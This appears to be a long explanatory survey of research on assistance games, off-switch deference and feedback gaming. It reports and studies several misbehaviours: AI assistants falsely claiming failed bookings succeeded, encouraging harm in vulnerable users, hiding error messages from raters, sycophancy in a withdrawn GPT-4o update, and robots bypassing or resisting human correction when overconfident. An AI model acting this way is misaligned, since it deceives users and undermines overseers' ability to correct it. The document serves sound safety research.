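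The method uses two approximations to save computation. It values each action as if the robot would know the task from the next step on, which overestimates the value of acting. It also assumes that the robot will never ask again, which underestimates the value of waiting to ask later. Myers and colleagues argue that these errors partly cancel, because the robot will probably find it worth asking once the possible tasks start to require different actions.

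Acting on a best guess can also become more dangerous as an agent becomes more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed, imperfect reward for outcomes. A humanoid robot with a random, untrained policy would fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot maximising a random reward would do everything it could to rearrange the world to increase that reward, and people would probably hate the result.

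Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed reward for outcomes makes a sufficiently capable agent do worse than a robot lying on the floor. Avoiding this requires either more information about what people want than is practical to collect or a limit on the agent's capabilities. With the right limit, the agent produces valuable outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that keeps revising its reward based on people's answers.

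### Reading a written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations. Mindermann and colleagues built on this method when they designed their questions about plane tickets.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt, grass and targets, and doesn't think of lava. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she writes for each type of terrain and $w$ the weights she truly wants. As in the ticket example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write weights that produce good behaviour in training:

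$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}.$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average amount of each terrain on the paths that $\tilde w$ produces in training, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Bayes' rule then turns this likelihood into a belief about $w$.

No training path crosses lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward Alice could have written. Changing the lava weight in $w$ therefore changes neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction. The robot learns what Alice thinks of grass, but its belief about lava doesn't change. A robot that took her reward literally would assume she had left out the penalty because lava is harmless.

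The robot still needs a way to act on this belief. Suppose its plausible weights for a lava cell are −10, 0 and 5, all equally likely. The direct path crosses one lava cell and is otherwise worth 8, while a detour is worth 6. The direct path is worth 6.3 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. It would do the same if it were certain that the lava weight was −1.7. In the worst case the direct path is worth −2, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

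Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning on small maps where lava covered 5% of the test terrain and none of the training terrain. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided lava. It also coped with a form of reward hacking. In training, two sensors always agreed about the terrain, but in the test, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot had no evidence about which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

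In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell and no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. It did worse when her reward depended on a classifier that first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. Those labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements, so the robot had to find weights that matched the intended behaviour and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

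Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose two rewards are plausible. Option A scores 1 under the first and 9 under the second, while option B scores 2 and 3. The worst case is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot picks B. Adding 10 to every score under the first reward doesn't change which option scores higher under it, but the worst cases become 9 for A and 3 for B, so the robot switches to A.

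The designer therefore has to choose which situation scores zero under every reward. If the starting position scores zero, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. In these experiments, using the average behaviour from training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold that its designer forgot to mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to solve this problem. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot plans cautiously and also asks the designer to compare reward functions for each new batch of environments. In a small grid world, it adapted quickly to features missing from earlier batches. Questions can remove the need for caution about a feature, but only after the robot has encountered it.

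### Keeping options open until the reward is known

Sometimes an agent doesn't yet know its reward but knows that somebody will tell it later. Similarly, a taxi driver waiting for a booking doesn't know the destination, but can wait within quick reach of many likely customers. A restaurant prepares ingredients before anyone orders. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) work out what the agent should do until it learns the reward.

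In their model, the agent starts with a probability distribution over rewards. At every step there is a chance $p$ that a person reveals the true one, and nothing the agent does can change that chance. They prove that until then, the agent should act as if each state $s$ had the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)],$$

with later rewards discounted by $(1-p)\gamma$ per step. The first part is the average reward for being in the state now. In the second, $V^*_R(s)$ is the most the agent could earn from that state onwards if $R$ turned out to be right, so the agent also gets credit for being ready to serve many possible rewards.

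Take a box of papers that is clutter with a probability of 80%. Shredding it earns 1 point a day from then on if it is clutter and loses 1 point a day if the manager needs it. Keeping it on the shelf earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives:

| State | Average reward today | Average best total once the reward is known | $R'$ if $p$ = 10% | $R'$ if $p$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shredded | 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.14 | 3.3 |
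| On the shelf | 0 | 7.2 | 0.72 | 3.6 |

Keeping the box on the shelf leaves the robot with better options, because it can still shred clutter later but can't put shredded papers back together. Keeping and shredding are equally good when $p$ is one third, which means an average wait of three days for an answer. If the robot expects an answer sooner, it should keep the box. If it expects no answer at all, its best option is to maximise the average reward, so it shreds the papers.

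The result gives a reason for earlier methods that penalise an agent for side effects. One of these, which Turner and colleagues tested on small grid worlds, penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other, randomly chosen goals. The penalty discourages the agent from, for example, pushing a crate into a corner where the crate will be permanently stuck. The result also makes the problem easier to solve. Planning with hidden information is generally intractable, but when the agent has a fixed chance of learning the reward at each step, the problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

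An agent that preserves its own options isn't always safe. Turner and colleagues warn that it may stop people from correcting it, since correction would prevent it from pursuing its present objective, or wander too far away for anyone to reach. Their model rules this out by assuming that the agent can't affect when it learns the reward. *AvE* (2020) proposes preserving the person's options instead. It rewards an assistant for increasing the person's control over their environment, so the assistant doesn't need to work out the person's goal.

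### One policy that both learns and acts

Acting, asking and preserving options are all parts of one problem, which researchers call an assistance game. Fern and colleagues described it in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game by:

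- a set of states, and a rule for how the state changes when the person takes action $a^H$ and the assistant takes action $a^R$;
- a set of possible reward parameters $\theta$, which only the person can see;
- a probability distribution over the first state and $\theta$;
- a shared reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$.

The person's policy $\pi_H$ depends on the state and on $\theta$. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ depends on everything that has happened so far, including what the person did. Together they try to maximise

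$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$.

In ordinary RLHF, a model of human approval scores the policy's behaviour, and that score is the policy's reward. Here the assistant's reward comes from the person's true reward function, and the person's actions are only evidence about that function.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance with a system in which one part learns the reward and a separate part then maximises it. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah explained the argument using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. A single policy can make the crust, wait for Alice, ask about the filling and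 finish the pie. The two-part system can't form this plan, because the part that acts doesn't know that more information is coming. It has to guess the filling or wait until the reward is settled before it starts.

Combining reward learning with planning also keeps an agent's questions relevant. A household robot that must first learn Alice's whole reward function might ask when she likes dinner, what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if Martians landed. All three answers are informative about her reward, but a robot that plans its day while it learns can postpone the last question until Martians land.

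The assistant can also learn from what people do during a task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the assistant can fetch a mixing bowl instead of watching her bake a whole pie and helping with the next one.

Alternating between the two parts, say ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't provide the same benefits, because neither part plans for what the other will do. The two approaches are equivalent if all the communication comes before any action. However, the argument compares ideal agents and doesn't show how to build one. An ideal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward Alice could have and update all of them whenever she does something, which is possible only in small problems.

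### Building a house without seeing the plan

Earlier experiments mostly used ten or fewer possible rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues created a much larger assistance game in an environment based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person and an assistant both place and break blocks in a space of 11 by 10 by 10, but only the person sees the plan of the house. There are ten types of block (counting air) and about $10^{400}$ possible houses. A correct action earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

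Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, and the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant places is wrong, and its reward also depends on what the person does, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to stop building. PPO did slightly better when the assistant was rewarded only for its own blocks. But the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant could then gain by keeping the person from building.

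AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to build. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can simulate the future because it knows the rules and can see the whole board. An assistant knows neither the reward nor what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero trains a network with four outputs:

- a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house;
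- a prediction of the person's next action;
- an estimate of the future reward;
- the assistant's own policy.

The program uses the first two outputs to simulate what would happen after each possible action, then trains the policy to imitate the results of this search. During training, a simulated person builds houses with known plans, so the program can compare every prediction with the right answer.

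With the first simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO. Laidlaw and colleagues then switched to a more realistic simulated person and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on current practice. One learned to predict what people build, much as a code-completion tool predicts code. The other also learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

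| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what people build | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke the other misplaced ones.

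The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated person as often as necessary. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test full RLHF, because people would find it hard to judge single steps such as moving left or up. The experiment therefore shows that an assistance game of this size can be solved, but not that solving one produces a better assistant than RLHF does.

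They suggest a similar approach for language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would chat with it, and another model that knows the task would judge the result. The assistant would still score badly if it fooled the user, and it would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. But the judge would also be an imperfect reward model, so the assistant could still over-optimise against it.

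### The assistant needs a model of the person

An assistant can infer people's goals by comparing their actions with what they would have done under each possible goal, so a wrong model of people leads to wrong conclusions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people with recordings of five real people building block houses. The two simulated people that maximised reward built much too quickly and predicted real actions poorly. Those that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, because their small mistakes accumulated. The best assistants came from a model of people that combined imitation with planning. This model finished 91% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people. It needed only 18 recorded sessions, but placing blocks is much easier to predict than what people want from a conversation.

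The definition of an assistance game also assumes that people know their own reward. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a person who is still learning what they like, such as someone who has never tasted durian. This person's choices partly reflect ignorance, so a robot that treats those choices as settled preferences may learn the wrong reward. The robot therefore has to form a belief about what the person believes their reward to be, which is far more complicated than forming a belief about the reward alone.

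In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan concluded that hardly anyone in AI safety had built on this work. Assistance games were too hard to apply to large models, and by 2022 RLHF, a much cruder method, had become standard. Chan also doubts that the theory was very fruitful. AssistanceZero is evidence against the objection that assistance games are too hard to apply to large models, at least for a task where a program can generate goals and score the results.

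A further difficulty is whether people act in order to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A can only continue with a block at the side, while shape B can continue with a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person builds as if working alone. If $b$ is its initial probability for A, then after the person adds a side block, that probability rises to at most

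$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If the robot starts out 70% sure of B, its probability for A rises from 30% to 46%, so it still builds B. If the person adds a block on top instead, the robot also builds B. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, a person who wants A cannot stop it from building B, however rationally they act.

Alternatively, the robot can assume that people choose actions to show what they want. Someone who wanted B could have shown it by placing a block on top, so the robot concludes that a person who places a block on the side must want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning finds the best joint strategy in games where each goal has an action that can identify it.

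Critics object that such a robot depends more on its model of the person. If someone who wants B adds a side block without meaning anything by it, they will get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even when the model is wrong, the robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. They tested the method on a simple block-building task, which can't show whether ordinary users would prefer a robot that treats every move as a signal.

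### What the new theory guarantees

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee. In their version of the game, a person and an assistant play $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees a preference $\theta_t$ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They start with no common language, so the person's actions must both earn reward and carry information.

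A joint plan specifies what the person does for each preference and how the assistant responds to each action. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ such plans, too many to check one by one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by the regret

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the pair actually received and the first sum is what the best fixed plan would have earned. For $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, about 63%, they prove that regret grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$. In the long run, the pair therefore earns at least 63% of what the best plan would have earned. The average shortfall from that level shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree in advance on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies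 for the assistant, regret grows like $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average shortfall takes only four times as many rounds.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. This limit comes from the hardest games, and an algorithm may do much better in a particular game.

The guarantee depends on conditions that a real assistant would rarely meet. The assistant must see the actual reward after every round, whereas in RLHF it would see only a person's judgement. The person must follow the learning algorithm that the theorem prescribes. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that influences what its user wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits in that case.

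### Would a trained network stay uncertain?

Although Shah thinks that AI systems should reason like assistants, he doubts that assistance games solve the problem for systems built by deep learning. If engineers wrote an agent's planning procedure by hand, they could build in a belief about the reward and a rule for updating it. Deep learning instead searches for a network that performs well on the training examples, and many different networks would. Some might track what people want and remain uncertain about it, while others might have learned habits that produce the same behaviour on those examples. Training constrains only the behaviour, so developers can't choose how the network reasons.

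AssistanceZero is a partial answer, because its developers trained one output specifically to represent uncertainty about the plan. But the assistant performed just as well when it used only its policy output, without any search. A network can therefore learn to act helpfully under uncertainty without calculating anything from an explicit belief when it acts. We don't know whether it would still hold back or watch for corrections in situations unlike its training, which are the situations Shah's doubt is about.

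### Deference fades as confidence grows

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows why an uncertain robot may let people switch it off. The robot can act, switch itself off or let a person decide. Let $u$ be how much the person values the action, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. If the person always decides correctly, they allow the action when $u$ is positive and stop it otherwise. Letting them decide is then worth

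$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\, 0),$$

so the robot never does better by deciding for itself. For the box of papers, letting the manager decide at no cost is worth $10(1-p)$. When the chance of harm is 1%, this is 1 point better than acting, and when it is 0.1%, it is only a tenth of a point better. A robot that is certain has nothing to gain from deferring.

The conclusion changes if people make mistakes. Suppose the manager gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Letting the manager decide is now worth

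$$0.9 \times 10(1-p) - 0.1 \times 100p = 9 - 19p.$$

Acting without consulting the manager is better whenever $p$ is below about 1.1%, even though consulting carries no penalty. A robot that is more than 98.9% sure its action is harmless would therefore bypass the manager. If its confidence is justified, this is an improvement, since the manager would have wrongly stopped one useful action in ten. But if the robot puts the chance of harm at 0.5% and it is really 10%, bypassing the manager earns −1 on average, while deferring would have earned 7.1.

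The robot's uncertainty therefore gives no protection when the robot is confidently wrong. If the right reward isn't among its candidates, more answers can make it practically certain of a wrong one, as in the example of the manager who cared about noise. It would then stop deferring when somebody needed to correct it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the argument to robots that learn from people's preferences. It confirms that a robot always defers to a fully rational person. When the person's rationality is limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants. An ordinary neural network that predicts a single reward for each action doesn't do this. Modelling uncertainty isn't sufficient, though, since the robot can still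 become too confident.

They also point out that the usual way of collecting preferences can make people look less rational than they are. Someone who has to choose between two options they can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot treats the change as a mistake and has less reason to defer to that person on other matters. Letting people say they can't compare the options removes this source of apparent error.

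Benavoli and colleagues propose a shutdown rule that doesn't depend on uncertainty. The robot ranks its options first by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction and only then by how well they accomplish the task, so it complies even if it is certain that stopping is a mistake. They note that this priority would be hard to learn from preference data, which suggests that designers would have to build it in. The rule takes effect only when a person notices that something is wrong and gives the instruction.

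## How training on people's reactions can corrupt the feedback

People can correct an agent only if they notice what it did wrong, and the agent's behaviour affects what they notice. It can also affect what they believe and want. An agent that learns from ratings can therefore raise its score either by doing better work or by influencing the people who rate it, and training reinforces whichever worked. If people rate a comforting falsehood higher than the truth, the next version of the agent tells it more often, more people approve, and their ratings go into the next round of training.

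Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe feedback gaming in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A feedback loop normally corrects a reward model because people mark down behaviour that the model overrates. In feedback gaming, people overrate the behaviour too, so the loop makes the error worse.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

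Some rating mistakes are random, such as misreading a response or pressing the wrong key. They are about equally likely to favor either response, so they cancel out over many ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, includes a test of this. Three people judged which response in each pair was more engaging. The developers trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on all the pairs, using one randomly chosen rater's answer for each pair. On new pairs with unanimous answers, both models were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% before training.

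The noisy answers were good enough for training but not for evaluation. Measured against single raters' answers, the second model's accuracy rose only from 59% to 60%, which would have hidden most of the improvement.

Other mistakes are systematic, meaning that most raters err in the same direction because the same fact is hidden from all of them or the same flattery pleases them. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

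### A booking that failed

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. An honest report of the failure earns a thumbs-up 20% of the time, and a false claim of success earns one 80% of the time. If users could see the error, only 5% would approve of the false claim. After $n$ ratings of each response, the standard error of the estimated approval rate is

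$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}} = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Ratings of each response | Average estimate for the false claim | Standard error | Distance from informed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 13 points | 75 points |
| 100 | 80% | 4 points | 75 points |
| 400 | 80% | 2 points | 75 points |
| 10,000 | 80% | 0.4 points | 75 points |

If an agent asks for ratings only while its standard error is above 2 points, it stops after 400 ratings of each response, with its estimate still 75 points too high. An ensemble of reward models wouldn't reveal the error, because every member would share it. The agent would also have little reason to ask again, since it expects one more rating to change nothing.

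Optimisation then turns this error into behaviour. Suppose the approval rate is the reward, so that the false claim scores 0.6 more than the honest report, and the starting policy makes the false claim 1% of the time. Under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the false claim by $e^{0.6/\beta}$:

| Weight of the KL penalty | Odds multiplied by | False claims after training |
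|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 403 | 80% |

Nobody in this example gives a dishonest rating, and the reward model predicts the ratings perfectly.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a similar case, in which an agent runs commands on a user's computer and raters see only a log file. If the agent can hide error messages, it may learn to do so, because raters then overestimate how well it did. The paper calls this deceptive inflation. Raters can also underestimate the agent. If they tend to assume that an empty log means failure, the agent may try to prove that it succeeded by filling the log with detailed output they would rather not read. The paper calls this overjustification.

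### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would lead a model to such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. In each round, the latest version of the Llama model talked to simulated users, and a language model scored each conversation. The researchers then trained the Llama model on the best conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst as thumbs-down examples. They repeated these rounds until the scores stopped improving. They used a training method that learns from separate good and bad examples because chatbot users rarely compare two answers side by side.

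The experiment covered four settings with 128,000 different opening situations:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs or stealing | Encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
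| Advice on a first step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme, although the only source of new behaviour was random sampling of the model's responses. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

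In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users, who rated good advice highly. The conversation's background described the rest as dependent on the chatbot and easily persuaded. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else appropriately. It did this even when the background didn't say they were gullible, as long as something else distinguished them from other users.

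Training can reward a model for encouraging only vulnerable users, even when encouraging everyone would greatly lower its score. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones approve of sensible advice, while 10% and 90% approve of encouragement. If 2% of users are vulnerable, overall approval is 79.0% when everyone gets sensible advice and 11.6% when everyone gets encouragement. It rises to 80.2% when vulnerable users get encouragement and the rest get sensible advice. A developer who looks only at the overall rating sees an improvement of 1.2 points.

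Standard tests also missed the problem. Scores on benchmarks for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth) and toxic language often barely changed, and the scores didn't change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked the therapy model to reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified encouraging harm as good for the user. The training had never included such reasoning.

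### Safety data and a second judge

The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into each round. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. They tried versions with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

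In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Like lying, this avoided the bad rating for a failed booking, but the judge was less likely to flag it.

The judge could detect open encouragement of drug use or extreme political views and removed much of it from the training data. The model still learned to encourage them from borderline conversations that the judge left in. In the booking and advice settings, the judge failed to detect much of the harm.

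### What simulated users can show

These experiments show that if some users reward harmful behaviour and the model can recognise them, a simple training method can find and reinforce that behaviour. Starting with a safety-trained model didn't prevent this. Simulating users allowed researchers to study the process without encouraging real people to use drugs.

The experiments don't show how many real users give such ratings, or how quickly a deployed chatbot would learn to exploit them. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems and wrote the instructions that determined the simulated ratings. They call the advice setting unrealistic because it assumes that a harmful choice leads to a pleasant experience and better ratings later in the conversation. They argue that the targeting result makes realism less important, since a small minority of real users giving such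 ratings would be enough for a model to learn the harmful behaviour. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

Paid raters are harder to manipulate than users. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a user may reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation they later rate.

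### A release that users liked

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward.

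OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the company doesn't say how much of the shift the ratings caused.

Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, and no release test measured it. The company released the update because the trial users had liked it.

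The trial was a weak check because part of its evidence was the same kind of rating used in training. If users approve of flattery when they rate a conversation, they will also approve of it in a trial, however many take part.

Two days after the release, early use had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began the rollback the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI's longer, later account also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

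### What Meta learned from user ratings

*CharacterFlywheel* covers fifteen versions of Meta's chat model, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The developers built models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. These predictions agreed well with their main reward model, but the developers judged them unsafe as a direct training target.

Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the prediction model learned to favour flattery. They also tended to rate the final answer and skip any clarifying question before it, so the model favoured long answers over questions. At Cursor, by contrast, the reward favoured asking questions too strongly. Meta's predictions could also depend on how satisfied the user had been earlier in the conversation, or on the type of conversation,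 instead of on the quality of the latest response. The developers eventually used these predictions only as additional scores when selecting training examples.

Version 12 is an example of optimizing a learned reward too far. On conversations from real users, the reward model preferred the new version's responses 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal test conversations, the rate was only 43.7%. In a trial with users, one measure of engagement was flat and another fell by 2.9%. The developers then decided to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and ideally around 60%, and the next three versions did better.

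The evidence for this limit comes mainly from one failure, so the limit may not apply to other products. The trials could detect that failure because they measured engagement separately from the reward model's score. But if a model had kept people talking in ways that were bad for them, engagement would have risen and the trials wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Do raters prefer to be agreed with?

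Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with false beliefs. Suppose the starting policy agrees with a user's false belief with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses, $m_0$ the average over its correcting responses, and $Z$ the average over all of them. The best policy under a KL penalty changes the probability of agreement by

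$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Agreement increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting policy agrees. If the booking assistant had initially lied one time in a million instead of 1% of the time, training with a KL weight of 0.1 would raise that rate to only about 0.04%.

The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so neither more ratings nor a better training method would remove the effect. Under light optimisation, the effect depends on the average log-odds with which raters choose agreement over correction. This differs from how often agreement wins, because a few firm rejections of agreement can outweigh many mild preferences for it. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time on nine out of ten pairs but only 1% of the time on the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly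 negative, so the reward model scores correction higher.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

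But human preference data may be less biased than this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade responses in three datasets of human judgements, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. People preferred the more agreeable response more often, but the margin was only 1.5 percentage points in the Community Alignment dataset, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena's votes and 10.6 points in HH-RLHF. Many pairs offered no choice between more and less agreement, because both responses were equally agreeable: about 70% of pairs in Community Alignment, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 40% in HH-RLHF. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

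For invalid moral claims, raters in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, preferred the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries take part in a study of diverse values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response, by 2.3 points. The datasets differ in both questions and raters, so we can't tell what caused the difference, but it is evidence that people don't always reward flattery.

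Even appropriate agreement can cause problems later, because a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. Information about the user can also make matters worse without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

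### When hiding something helps the person

An assistant may limit what people see for reasons other than winning better ratings. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant whose reward is the person's true reward, as in the assistance games described earlier, when neither the assistant nor the person sees everything. The paper defines observation interference as an action that gives the person less information than another available action with otherwise identical effects.

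In their first example, the assistant has no reason to interfere. It installs software on a remote machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation works half the time. The person decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns on logging, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals failures that an assistant trained on approval may gain by hiding.

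Emmons and colleagues also find three situations in which interference can help:

- **The assistant knows something it can't say.** A person sees ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software. If it can't send a message, it can help by hiding the incompatible versions.
- **The assistant needs to learn a preference.** A person is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors. The assistant makes one of them look as if it has a graphics processor, so that the choice reveals which kind the person prefers. It can then choose better for them later.
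- **Too much detail leads to mistakes.** A short summary tells a person which of two settings is better, while the full manual also says by how much. In the example, people choose more reliably when they think the difference is large.

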